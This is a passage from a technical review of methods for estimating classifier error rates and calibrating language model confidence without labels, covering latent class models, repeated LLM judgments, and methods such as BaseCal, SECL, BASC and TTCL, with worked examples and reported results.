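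They next used the fitted model to find recordings by the same speaker and corrected the labels accordingly. This lowered Cllr to 0.43, compared with 0.33 with true labels. On shorter recordings, however, the same step raised Cllr from 0.63 to 0.71. A stricter threshold for deciding that two recordings match would have lowered it to about 0.40, but finding that threshold required labelled data.

Recordings that users provide when they register also have known identities. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, found that these recordings cannot be treated as typical different-speaker examples. The recordings tend to cluster by session, and standard score normalisation based on them rejected some speakers entirely. Heo and colleagues instead use features of the scores that do not change when all of a speaker's scores shift or stretch, and report better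 accuracy on synthetic data and recorded meetings.

Guessed labels can also fail if the assumed class proportions are wrong. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) studies a detector of fake speech. On its original test data, the detector could separate real from fake speech with an error rate of 0.2%. On recordings from the internet, the original threshold rejected 79% of real speech, and the average of the error rates for real and fake speech was 39.5%. Labelling the top quarter of scores as real and the bottom quarter as fake, then refitting the calibration, lowered this average to 24.4%.

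On a second dataset, where 96% of recordings were fake, the same correction raised the average error from 17% to 50% because the detector accepted every recording. Only 4% of the recordings were real, so at least 84% of the top-scoring quarter had to be fake. Aligning the overall mean and spread of the scores also raised the average error, to 45% on the internet recordings. Zhou and Wang did not test a mixture model, which would estimate the share of real speech instead of assuming it.

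## Language models as annotators: using repeated judgments in place of labels

The speaker recognition method separates two classes using one score per pair, but it has to assume the shape of each class's score distribution. With several judgments of the same item, we can also measure how often they agree. If the errors are independent, these agreement rates are enough to estimate how often each annotator is wrong, without any correct labels. Developers often use language models as annotators, for example to decide whether a customer was satisfied or whether an answer to a maths problem is correct. They can easily get several judgments by asking several models, or one model several times.

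### Learning error rates from agreement

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the idea of using repeated judgments in place of labels, for patient records that contain errors. Their latent class model treats each patient's true answer as a hidden class and gives each observer their own error rates. It assumes conditional independence, meaning that given the true answer, one observer's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely.

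EM starts from a guess, such as the majority vote. As with the speaker scores, it then alternates between computing how likely each answer is to be the true one and re-estimating the error rates and class shares.

For example, suppose 30% of items are positive. Annotator A misses 10% of positives and flags 5% of negatives, while B and C each miss 40% and flag 30%. If A says "yes" to an item and the others say "no", the probability that an item is positive and gets these votes is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.043, and the probability that it is negative and gets them is 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.017. The item therefore has a 72% chance of being positive, even though the majority said "no".

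### Asking one model several times

If all the judgments come from one language model, they share the same error rates and only the number of "yes" votes matters. Write p for the share of positives, and a and b for the rates at which the model says "yes" to positives and negatives. With N independent judgments per item, the number of "yes" votes follows a mixture of two binomial distributions:

P(k) = p × Binomial(k; N, a) + (1 − p) × Binomial(k; N, b).

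Suppose 30% of items are positive, and the model misses 20% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives. Three judgments per item then give these results.

| "Yes" votes | Share of items | Chance of a true positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 19.9% | 14% |
| 2 | 13.4% | 86% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 99.5% |

A developer sees only the middle column, but can work backwards from it. The model says "yes" 31% of the time. Two judgments of the same item are both "yes" 19.9% of the time, and all three are "yes" 15.4% of the time. This gives three equations for three unknowns:

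- p × a + (1 − p) × b = 0.31
- p × a² + (1 − p) × b² = 0.199
- p × a³ + (1 − p) × b³ = 0.1543

The only solutions are p = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, and the same solution with the two classes swapped. We can rule out the swapped one by assuming that the model beats chance, which only requires a to be larger than b. A model that flags 79% of negatives still meets this assumption if it flags more than 79% of positives.

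### Why two judgments are not enough

With two judgments per item, there is no third equation. With the same model, 57.9% of items would get no "yes" votes, 22.2% would get one and 19.9% would get two. Each row below reproduces these figures exactly.

| Share of positives | "Yes" to positives | "Yes" to negatives | Chance of a positive after one "yes" in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 43% |
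| 48% | 64% | 0% | 100% |
| 18% | 100% | 16% | 0% |

K hidden classes have K rates and K − 1 free shares, for a total of 2K − 1 unknowns. N judgments have N + 1 possible counts, whose shares add up to 1, so they supply N independent numbers. N must therefore be at least 2K − 1, or three for two classes. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) credits Teicher with proving in 1961 that 2K − 1 judgments are also enough, and *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites the same condition from Blischke's 1964 paper.

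The classes must also have different rates. If a and b are equal, the counts have the same distribution whatever the share of positives. If they are close, the likelihood is nearly flat, so very different parameters fit almost equally well. The two classes are revealed by extra variance in the counts, which becomes a hundred times smaller when the gap between a and b becomes ten times smaller.

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening with a language model that checked solutions to maths problems. The model's acceptance rates for valid and invalid solutions differed by only 3 percentage points. Using eight judgments on each of 120 solutions, EM estimated that the model rejected 27% of valid ones. With 300 solutions, the estimate fell to 8%, further from the true figure of 61%.

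### When a model repeats its mistakes

The main threat to these methods is correlated errors. A language model may misjudge an ambiguous item every time it is asked. Medical tests have the same problem, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains, because several tests may measure the same substance or all miss mild cases.

In the extreme case, the model always repeats its first answer, so 31% of items in the running example would get three "yes" votes and 69% would get none. The binomial mixture would then estimate the model's error rate as zero and give the unanimous "yes" items a 100% chance of being positive, when the correct figure is 77%.

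Partial correlation also causes large errors. Suppose the error rates are the same, but within each class, two judgments of the same item have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows the results of fitting the binomial mixture to votes generated from the beta-binomial model described below.

| "Yes" votes | Share of items | True chance of a positive | Chance according to the binomial mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
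| 0 | 60.5% | 4% | Below 0.1% |
| 1 | 8.9% | 32% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 55% | 95% |
| 3 | 22.9% | 88% | Above 99.9% |

The mixture estimates that the model misses 10% of positives and flags 4% of negatives, both about half the true rates. It still reproduces the shares of items exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem.

In simulations of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming the tests' errors were independent biased the estimates, but did much less harm than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

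### The beta-binomial model

Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025, revised 2026), add the correlation to the model. They give each item its own probability of a "yes" vote, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution on values between 0 and 1. The average probability is still a for positives and b for negatives. A new parameter, ρ, is the correlation between two judgments of the same item, which they assume is the same for both classes. When ρ = 0, the model is the binomial mixture. As ρ approaches 1, most items get either all "yes" or all "no" votes.

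The correlation limits how much repeated judgments can add. N judgments are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.7, ten judgments are worth 1.4, and no number of judgments can be worth more than 1 / 0.7, also about 1.4.

Estimating ρ requires more judgments per item. Zhang and Martinez prove that four are necessary but not always sufficient, and that five are enough for almost all parameter values. If ρ is exactly 1, no number is enough. In their counterexample for four judgments, half the items are positive, the model misses 10% of positives and flags 15% of negatives, and ρ is 0.5. The vote counts are identical to those from a population with 25% positives, a model that misses 5% of positives and flags 38% of negatives, and a ρ of 0.71.

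Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight language models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. Of the 250 items, 150 came from a balanced set and 100 from a harder set where 24% of responses were correct. Each model judged each item ten times under each of three prompts, one of which left out the reference answer. For their main comparison, Zhang and Martinez fitted the binomial mixture and the beta-binomial model without using the human labels, then checked the estimates against them.

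On the balanced set, the correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The binomial mixture underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for b, the rate of accepting wrong responses, never contained the value computed from human labels.

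The beta-binomial model's intervals for b contained that value in 19 of 21 cases on the balanced set and 12 of 21 on the harder set. On the balanced set, the intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 for the binomial mixture. The beta-binomial model represents its uncertainty more accurately, but it often can't estimate the error rates with any precision.

Simulations show how much the correlation matters. The true error rates added up to 25%, and each simulated model judged 250 items ten times.

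| Correlation | Average error in the total: binomial | Beta-binomial | Interval coverage: binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 points | −0.2 points | 96% | 96% |
| 0.50 | −8.7 points | −1.6 points | 1% | 88% |
| 0.75 | −16.8 points | −10.0 points | 0% | 56% |
| 0.90 | −21.7 points | −18.7 points | 0% | 36% |

The correction therefore works best at moderate correlations, but many of the real models had correlations above 0.7. These intervals come from a quicker method than the Bayesian one used on the real data, so the two sets of coverage figures are not directly comparable.

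### Truth or consistent answers

A latent class model finds two groups of items that explain the votes, but the votes don't guarantee that these groups are the correct and incorrect answers. If a language model judges each answer ten times and always rejects correct answers written in an unusual form, those answers get ten "no" votes and can't be distinguished by vote counts alone from the many wrong answers that also get ten.

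The beta-binomial model allows for positive items that get no "yes" votes, and it predicts some when the correlation is high. But its estimate of how many there are depends on the assumed beta distributions and the shared correlation. If the real distributions have a different shape, the estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data.

Zhang and Martinez group their results for the 42 combinations by the acceptance gap, a − b, which shows when the hidden class is close to the truth. AUC is the chance that the fitted model ranks a random correct response above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

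| Acceptance gap | Combinations | AUC | Average error in share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.48 | 34 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.70 | 12 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.85 | 5 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.96 | 3 points |

In seven of the combinations in the first row, all from the harder set without reference answers, the language model accepted wrong responses at least as often as correct ones. The fitted model ranked items worse than chance in all seven because it treated the group with more "yes" votes as the correct one. The hidden class is therefore best understood as the language model's consistent answer, which is close to the truth only if the language model is usually right. Zhang and Martinez recommend measuring the gap on a small labelled sample before relying on the method.

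### Estimating the reliability of several models

Different language models may make different mistakes, so agreement among them can be more informative than one model's agreement with itself. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) combines nine small models using a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's method. The method gives each model a single reliability π, the probability that it answers correctly, and assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options.

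EM estimates the reliabilities from unlabelled questions. With K options, a model's vote then has a weight of

log(π × (K − 1) / (1 − π)).

With four options, a model that is right 75% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 40% of the time has a weight of 0.7. The better model narrowly outweighs three of the weaker ones combined. A model that guesses at random has a weight of zero.

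Rozza and colleagues prove that the reliabilities are identifiable if there are at least three options, the models' errors are independent, and at least three models have reliabilities different from 1/K. Their proof gives a formula. Write A₂ for how much more often two models agree than the 1/K expected by chance, and A₃ for a similar measure of three-way agreement that subtracts what pairwise agreement explains. The reliability of the third model is

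1/K + (K − 1) / (K − 2) × A₃ / A₂.

For example, suppose three models are right on 70%, 60% and 50% of four-option questions. The first two agree on 46% of questions, so A₂ is 0.21, and A₃ is 0.035. The formula gives the third model an accuracy of 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.035 / 0.21 = 0.50, or 50%.

Unlike the binomial mixture, this result doesn't require any model to beat chance. With three or more options, wrong answers are spread out, which distinguishes them from right ones. With two options, all wrong answers are the same and K − 2 is zero, so the formula doesn't work.

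The researchers tested the method on 1,560 questions, mostly multiple choice, using eight sampled answers per model. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions.

| Method | Uses labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 63.0% |
| Average of the models' answer distributions | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | To choose the model | 75.0% |
| Weighted average, reliabilities from labels | Yes | 76.2% |
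| Weighted average, reliabilities from agreement | No | 76.9% |

The difference between the last two rows was not significant after the researchers accounted for variation between refits. Most of the gain over the best single model came from arithmetic problems, where that model was comparatively weak.

The method was overconfident. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 99.1%, but only 76.9% were right, and its ECE was 0.223. This is partly because it counts eight samples from one model as eight independent pieces of evidence. Overcounting evidence can distort the probabilities even when the options are ranked well enough to pick the right answer. Counting the eight samples as one piece of evidence lowered the ECE to 0.155, which is still high.

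### Errors that models share

The models also shared mistakes. When two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer over 10 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent. This was equally true of models with different pretraining lineages. To account for this, Rozza and colleagues added a shared wrong answer to the statistical model, but accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

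*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while the expected number under independence was less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that neither model family nor prompt style nor training seed fully explained the shared errors. Choosing models from different companies therefore does not reliably produce independent judgments.

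Adding correlations between annotators to a latent class model can leave too little information to fit it. Three annotators answering yes-or-no questions can produce eight combinations of answers, whose frequencies give only seven independent numbers because they sum to one. The basic model already has seven unknowns: two error rates per annotator and the share of positives. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes this problem for medical tests, where adding terms for dependence leaves no unique estimate.

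If EM's statistical model is misspecified, the fit with the highest likelihood can also be wrong. When Rozza and colleagues used one answer per model, a solution that gave the strongest models negative weights had an accuracy of about 9%, but a higher likelihood than the much better solution EM reached from their usual starting point. When they used sampled answers but counted them as one piece of evidence, 58 of 84 groups of three models collapsed to an average accuracy of 16%. A developer could detect most of these failures without labels, because the combined answer rarely matched the most common one.

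### Calibrating a classifier with unreliable labels

Annotators' estimated error rates can also help recalibrate a separate classifier. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) groups cases by the classifier's confidence and applies the adjusted count, (h − b) / (a − b), within each group, where h is the share of cases in the group that an annotator labels "yes".

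Suppose a classifier correctly gives 80% confidence to a group of cases. An annotator with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 would label 66% of them "yes", so a developer who trusted these labels would wrongly lower the confidence to 66%. The formula gives (0.66 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 80%.

The adjusted count failed within score groups when it used the classifier's own predictions, because grouping by score changed the error rates of those predictions. Here separate annotators provide the labels, and the method assumes that the annotators' error rates are the same at every level of the classifier's confidence.

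Three informative annotators with independent errors are enough to estimate these rates. Two are enough if the developer also splits the cases into a high-score and a low-score group with different shares of positives. In each group, the developer measures three frequencies: how often each annotator labels a case positive and how often both do. The six frequencies determine two error rates for each annotator and the share of positives in each group.

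Hanada and Futami tested this on four tabular datasets with two to four simulated annotators. They recalibrated by replacing each score with the average label in its group. The table gives the ECE measured with the original labels.

| Dataset | No recalibration | Using raw annotations | Using corrected annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| CreditDefault | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
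| HMDA | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| MEPS | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

The simulated errors depended only on the annotator and the true class, as the method requires. The researchers also used real human labels for CIFAR-10 images, sorted into animals and vehicles, where these assumptions may not hold. Recalibrating on the raw answers lowered the ECE measured against those answers from 0.028 to 0.005, but raised it against the original labels. The corrected version raised the ECE against the raw answers and lowered it against the original labels.

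Neither test used language models as annotators. Cases that are hard for the classifier may also be hard for a language model, which would then make more errors where the classifier's confidence is near 50%. The correction would apply the same error rates to hard and easy cases, so the recalibrated scores could still be wrong.

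## Language model answers: replacing labels with the model's other signals

The annotators in the previous section gave yes-or-no judgments. Language models also answer open-ended questions, where the answer can be any text and the confidence score should be the probability that the answer is correct. Methods that estimate class proportions fit this task badly because it has no fixed list of classes whose proportions could change.

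With "correct" and "incorrect" as the two classes, label shift requires the distribution of confidence scores among correct answers to be the same on every set of questions, and likewise among incorrect answers. This assumption can fail badly. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, stated an average confidence of 98.3% both on AMC, a set of maths competition problems, and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users. It answered 63% of the AMC problems correctly, but only 10% of Natural Questions. The adjusted count based on average scores would give the same accuracy for both sets. Importance weighting doesn't help much either, because hardly any labelled maths problems resemble a question about history.

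Four methods from 2026 replace correctness with a quantity that developers can measure without labels. One uses the probability that an earlier version of the model assigns to the answer, another uses the model's assessment of its own answer, and two use how often the model repeats the answer. How well each method works depends on how closely its substitute tracks correctness on the new questions.

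### The base model's probabilities

Developers usually build a chat model by training a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, then post-training it to follow instructions and give better answers. Post-training tends to make the model overconfident. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked this through the published stages of Olmo2, a 7-billion-parameter model. On trivia questions, the ECE of its token probabilities rose from 0.163 after the first stage of post-training to 0.196 after the second and 0.212 after the third. In all three model families they examined, the base model was better calibrated than the post-trained one.

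BaseCal therefore uses the base model to score the post-trained model's answers:

1. The post-trained model answers the question.
2. The base model reads the question and the answer, and gives a probability for each token of the answer based on everything before it.
3. The average of these probabilities becomes the confidence score.

For example, an answer of three tokens with base probabilities of 90%, 60% and 60% gets a confidence of 70%.

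A variant called BaseCal-Proj needs less computation because it doesn't run the base model on every answer. It uses the hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. The researchers run the post-trained and base models once on the same answers and fit a linear map from the post-trained model's hidden states to the base model's. After deployment, they apply this map and pass the result through the base model's final layer. Fitting the map requires questions but not their correct answers.

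The table shows the ECE on five datasets, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and the other datasets have free-form answers. Temperature scaling uses labels.

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own token probabilities | 0.242 | 0.483 | 0.399 | 0.524 | 0.204 |
| BaseCal | 0.057 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.277 | 0.041 |
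| BaseCal-Proj | 0.070 | 0.286 | 0.195 | 0.320 | 0.058 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.047 | 0.084 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.143 |

BaseCal lowered ECE by an average of 42.9% compared with the best earlier methods that use no labels, and BaseCal-Proj lowered it by 35.3%. However, the remaining error on Natural Questions and SQuAD is more than three times that of temperature scaling. Larger models did better. On TriviaQA, BaseCal's ECE was 0.112 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.044 for the 72-billion-parameter version.

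The method assumes that the base model is calibrated on the new questions. Suppose much of its training text contains the error that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The post-trained model answers "Sydney", the base model also assigns that answer a high probability, and the wrong answer gets a high confidence score.

Tan and colleagues tested BaseCal-Proj under shift by fitting the map on one dataset of questions and using it on another. For Llama 3.1, the ECE was on average the same as when they fitted and tested the map on the same dataset, while moving a fitted temperature between datasets raised ECE by 0.089. This is good evidence that the map carries over to new questions, but it doesn't show that the base model is calibrated on them. On Natural Questions, Llama's ECE was 0.249 even with a map fitted on that dataset.

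Problems that need several steps of reasoning break the assumption more clearly. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, used base models to score the answers of five Qwen3 models. The Qwen3 models averaged 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the base models were given only the final answers, the calibration error was 0.81, on a version of ECE that gives large gaps more weight. With accuracy so high, an error this large means the base models gave correct answers very low probabilities, probably because they could not do the calculation in one step.

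Including the reasoning lowered the error to 0.40, but the scores then tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones (AUC 0.39). The result was more mixed on WebQuestions. Base-model scores that included the reasoning had a calibration error of 0.136 there, compared with 0.204 for agreement among 100 sampled answers, but their AUC was still only 0.43.

BaseCal's calibration also depends on how difficult the questions are. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B, the ECE was 0.06 on MATH500, a general set of maths problems, and 0.64 on the much harder AIME 2024 competition. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test complex reasoning or long answers.

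### The model's check of its own answer

A developer can also show a model its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read off the probability of the token "True". This probability, known as P(True), requires no second model. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use P(True) to retrain a model's stated confidence while the model is in use. Their method, SECL, has three stages.

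SECL detects a shift by tracking the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. It adds up how far the entropy exceeds its running average, less a small tolerance. If the total rises more than 3 above its lowest point, SECL calibrates on the next 50 questions.

For each question in the burst, the model gives an answer and a confidence level from 0 to 9, where 7 stands for 70% to 80%. SECL then computes P(True) for that answer and for several alternatives. On a multiple-choice question, the alternatives are the other options. Otherwise, the model generates four. SECL makes this comparison because models tend to affirm whatever answer they are shown. If a model gives its own answer and each of four alternatives a P(True) of 90%, the normalised score for its answer is only 20%.

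**Adjusting the confidence.** If the stated confidence and the normalised score are more than one level apart, SECL trains the model to move its confidence part of the way toward the score. It caps the gap at 15 percentage points and sets the target half that distance from the stated confidence. For a stated confidence of 90% and a score of 30%, the new target is 82.5%. The training changes only a small set of added weights, about 0.01% to 0.02% of the model's size. These changes accumulate from question to question, but SECL always computes P(True) with the original model, so they cannot distort their own training signal.

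Hedna and colleagues tested SECL on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received 2,000 questions in sequence, 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC (school science), and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). All but GSM8K were multiple-choice in the main test. SECL trained on 6% to 26% of the questions and lowered the ECE of stated confidence by 56% to 78%.

SECL reduced the ECE of Llama 3.2-3B from 0.170 to 0.050. The raw P(True) had an ECE of 0.161 and the normalised score 0.065, so most of the signal's quality comes from comparing alternatives. SECL was better calibrated than the signal it learned from, perhaps because many small, limited steps average out the errors on individual questions. The researchers concluded from ablations, in which they changed one part at a time, that the quality of this signal limits how well SECL can do.

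SECL doesn't need labels while it runs, but the researchers used some to set it up. They took the best settings from their ablations, which needed correct answers to measure calibration. They also chose these four models because the normalised score was better calibrated than stated confidence for each one.

That last condition is SECL's main assumption, and a developer without labels cannot check it. To justify it, Hedna and colleagues cite a theorem by Kalai and colleagues that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of misjudging whether an answer is valid. But the theorem only compares error rates, so it doesn't imply that the model is calibrated when it judges its own mistakes. In the Sydney example, the model might give a high P(True) to "Sydney" and a low one to "Canberra", and SECL would then leave the confidence high or even raise it.

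Results from the other papers suggest that whether the condition holds depends on the task. In Tan and colleagues' tests, which were mostly on factual questions, raw P(True) had a clearly higher ECE than stated confidence in 12 of 15 model-dataset pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' maths tests, P(True) had a lower average ECE than stated confidence for all three models. For Qwen3-4B, the averages were 0.248 for P(True) and 0.428 for stated confidence. Neither comparison used SECL's normalised score, which may be more reliable.

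The shift detector can also miss the cases that matter most. In the version Hedna and colleagues describe, only a rise in entropy triggers it. If the questions change from difficult maths to popular misconceptions that the model repeats with high confidence, entropy may fall, and SECL would not start a calibration burst.

### Agreement between sampled answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each token partly at random. An answer's self-consistency is the probability that another sampled answer agrees with it. BASC, a method from Zollo and colleagues, uses self-consistency as the target for confidence, whereas the mixture models in the previous section used repeated judgments to estimate error rates.

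Estimating self-consistency for one question can take dozens of samples, but BASC needs only two per question. If an answer has a self-consistency of 60%, a second answer agrees with it 60% of the time. One comparison shows only "agree" or "disagree", but averaging over many questions recovers the probability. For example, if the second answer agrees on 60 of 100 questions where the model's token probabilities average about 90%, the confidence for such answers should be 60%. In symbols, with B for agreement (1 or 0), S for self-consistency and U for any score computed from the first answer,

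average of B given U = average of S given U.

BASC has two stages:

1. Choose a score. This can be the model's average token probability, or a logistic regression that learns to predict agreement from the model's last hidden state.
2. On separate questions, collect the score of one answer and whether a second answer agrees. Fit a rising step function (isotonic regression) from score to agreement.

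After deployment, the model generates one answer, and the step function turns its score into a confidence.

Zollo and colleagues prove that the calibration error with respect to self-consistency shrinks towards zero as the number of questions in the second stage grows, however poor the score is. The guarantee requires the new questions to come from the same distribution. It is also weak at realistic sample sizes, since halving the bound takes more than 64 times as many questions. For correctness, they give a second bound:

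calibration error for correctness ≤ calibration error for self-consistency + average gap between self-consistency and correctness,

where the last term compares the two among answers with the same confidence. Unlabelled data can reduce the first term on the right but provide no information about the second.

The researchers tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on two maths datasets and three sets of factual questions, using 400 questions from each for calibration. Some models could not follow the answer format for the factual questions, which left 36 pairings of model and dataset. The table gives average results without a distribution shift.

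| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| BASC with token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC with learned score, two answers per question | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement among 100 samples for each test question | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| The same two stages with correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

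BASC with token probabilities had the lowest ECE of the methods that don't use labels, but it separated right from wrong answers no better than those probabilities did alone. Skipping the second stage roughly doubled the ECE of the learned score. Neither the sampling temperature nor the method of deciding whether two factual answers match made a significant difference.

For the shift tests, the researchers calibrated on one set of questions and tested on another. The language tests used maths problems in eight languages. In one, the researchers calibrated on Romance languages and tested on the rest. The other shifts were between the two maths datasets or among the three sets of factual questions. The table gives the ECE.

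| Method | New languages | New maths dataset | New factual dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| BASC with token probabilities | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC with learned score | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples for each test question | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The formal guarantee doesn't cover these tests, but BASC with a learned score had a lower average ECE than token probabilities in all three. On maths, the gain was small, and BASC with token probabilities did worse than no calibration. The researchers suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement differs between datasets.

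The last row measures agreement directly on the new questions, so it contains no error from moving the step function. On maths, the error in that row was small, so most of BASC's error seems to come from the move. A developer could avoid much of that error by collecting pairs of answers to the new questions, which requires no labels, and fitting BASC again. On factual questions, however, the ECE was 0.141 even with 100 samples. Most of that error seems to come from agreement failing to track correctness, and refitting would not remove it.

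A model that repeats its mistakes is the extreme case. Suppose it always gives the right answer to 700 of 1,000 questions and the same wrong answer to each of the other 300, including "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. Every pair of answers to the same question agrees, so BASC assigns 100% confidence to all of them. Its calibration error with respect to self-consistency is zero, as the theorem guarantees for large samples, but only 70% of the answers are right. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits such errors. Combining agreement with the other signals might not reveal them either, because an error from the training text could also get a high probability from the base model and a high P(True).

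### Adapting answers and confidence together

Test-Time Calibration Learning (TTCL), the method of Zhang and colleagues, also uses agreement, but it retrains the model on the target questions themselves. It aims to improve the answers as well as the stated confidence:

1. The original model answers each target question 32 times. TTCL stores the share of each answer in a cache.
2. The model then answers each question another 32 times and states a confidence each time. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer in the cache, and 0 otherwise.
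3. The stated confidence earns a separate penalty, the squared difference between it and the answer's share in the cache.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The first reward affects only the reasoning and the answer, and the penalty affects only the stated confidence.
5. After each pass through the questions, TTCL updates the cache, giving 99% weight to the old shares and 1% to the new ones.

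For example, suppose 20 of the first 32 answers are "12" and 8 are "15". A later response that gives "15" with 90% confidence gets no reward for its answer. Its penalty is (0.90 − 0.25)², or about 0.42, so training pushes the confidence for this answer towards 25%.

The slow cache prevents a feedback loop. When the researchers took the targets from the current answers instead, Qwen3-4B settled on wrong answers to some AIME problems. As a wrong answer's share of the samples rose, so did its confidence target, and stated confidence climbed towards 100%. With the cache, the original answers still have two-thirds of the weight after 40 updates. By then, the target for a wrong answer that started with a 40% share can have risen to only 60%, even if every later sample repeats it.

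The cache does not protect against this if the model's answers were consistent from the start. If all 32 original answers are "Sydney", the confidence target is 100% before any training, and the first reward trains the model to keep giving that answer.

Zhang and colleagues prove that TTCL's calibration objective differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between an answer's share and its probability of being correct. This bound can be weak even when the shares are perfectly calibrated. If a question has one right answer, each response is either right or wrong, so its probability of being correct is 1 or 0. Suppose every response has a share of 70% and 70% of the responses are right. The shares are then perfectly calibrated, but the average gap is 0.42 and the bound is 0.84, for an objective that can only lie between 0 and 1.

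In experiments across eight sets of maths and factual questions and three models, TTCL lowered ECE by 71% on average and raised accuracy by 40% in relative terms. To test it under shift, the researchers first calibrated Qwen3-8B with labelled maths problems. The calibrated model's ECE was 0.080 on AMC but 0.730 on Natural Questions. They then applied TTCL to each of five sets of factual questions. The last column gives the Brier score of always forecasting the final accuracy, which can't be known without labels.

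| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.8% → 3.9% | 0.768 → 0.270 | 0.656 → 0.136 | 0.037 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 18.2% → 20.8% | 0.640 → 0.225 | 0.571 → 0.201 | 0.165 |
| Natural Questions | 12.6% → 15.0% | 0.730 → 0.290 | 0.666 → 0.183 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | 14.1% → 18.4% | 0.633 → 0.292 | 0.553 → 0.219 | 0.150 |
| TriviaQA | 25.7% → 29.3% | 0.599 → 0.426 | 0.559 → 0.344 | 0.207 |

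TTCL greatly reduced the error on all five datasets, but the constant forecast would still have had a better Brier score on each. The adapted scores are more useful for ranking answers. On Natural Questions, for example, adaptation raised the AUC from 0.658 to 0.863.

The model also remained overconfident. On Natural Questions, its average stated confidence was 44%, but only 15% of its answers were correct. TTCL trains confidence towards the share of samples that give the same answer, so repeated wrong answers would produce this overconfidence.

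The shares matter because treating the most common answer as certainly correct teaches the model to be certain of it, even where the original samples were divided. In an ablation that treated that answer as the correct label for both rewards, Qwen3-4B's ECE on Natural Questions was 0.836, compared with 0.155 for TTCL.

Zhang and colleagues measured all these results on the same questions they had used for adaptation, so the results apply most directly to a developer with a fixed batch of questions to answer. They are weaker evidence about new questions of the same kind. Some of the sets were also small, with 30 problems from each year of AIME and 200 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

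## Safety classifiers: noticing when the assumptions fail, and what a few labels add

A safety classifier flags harmful text in a language model's prompts or replies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such classifiers as standard for the most advanced models. Some are separate models that process the text itself. Others, called probes, are small classifiers that take the language model's hidden states as input and need less compute.

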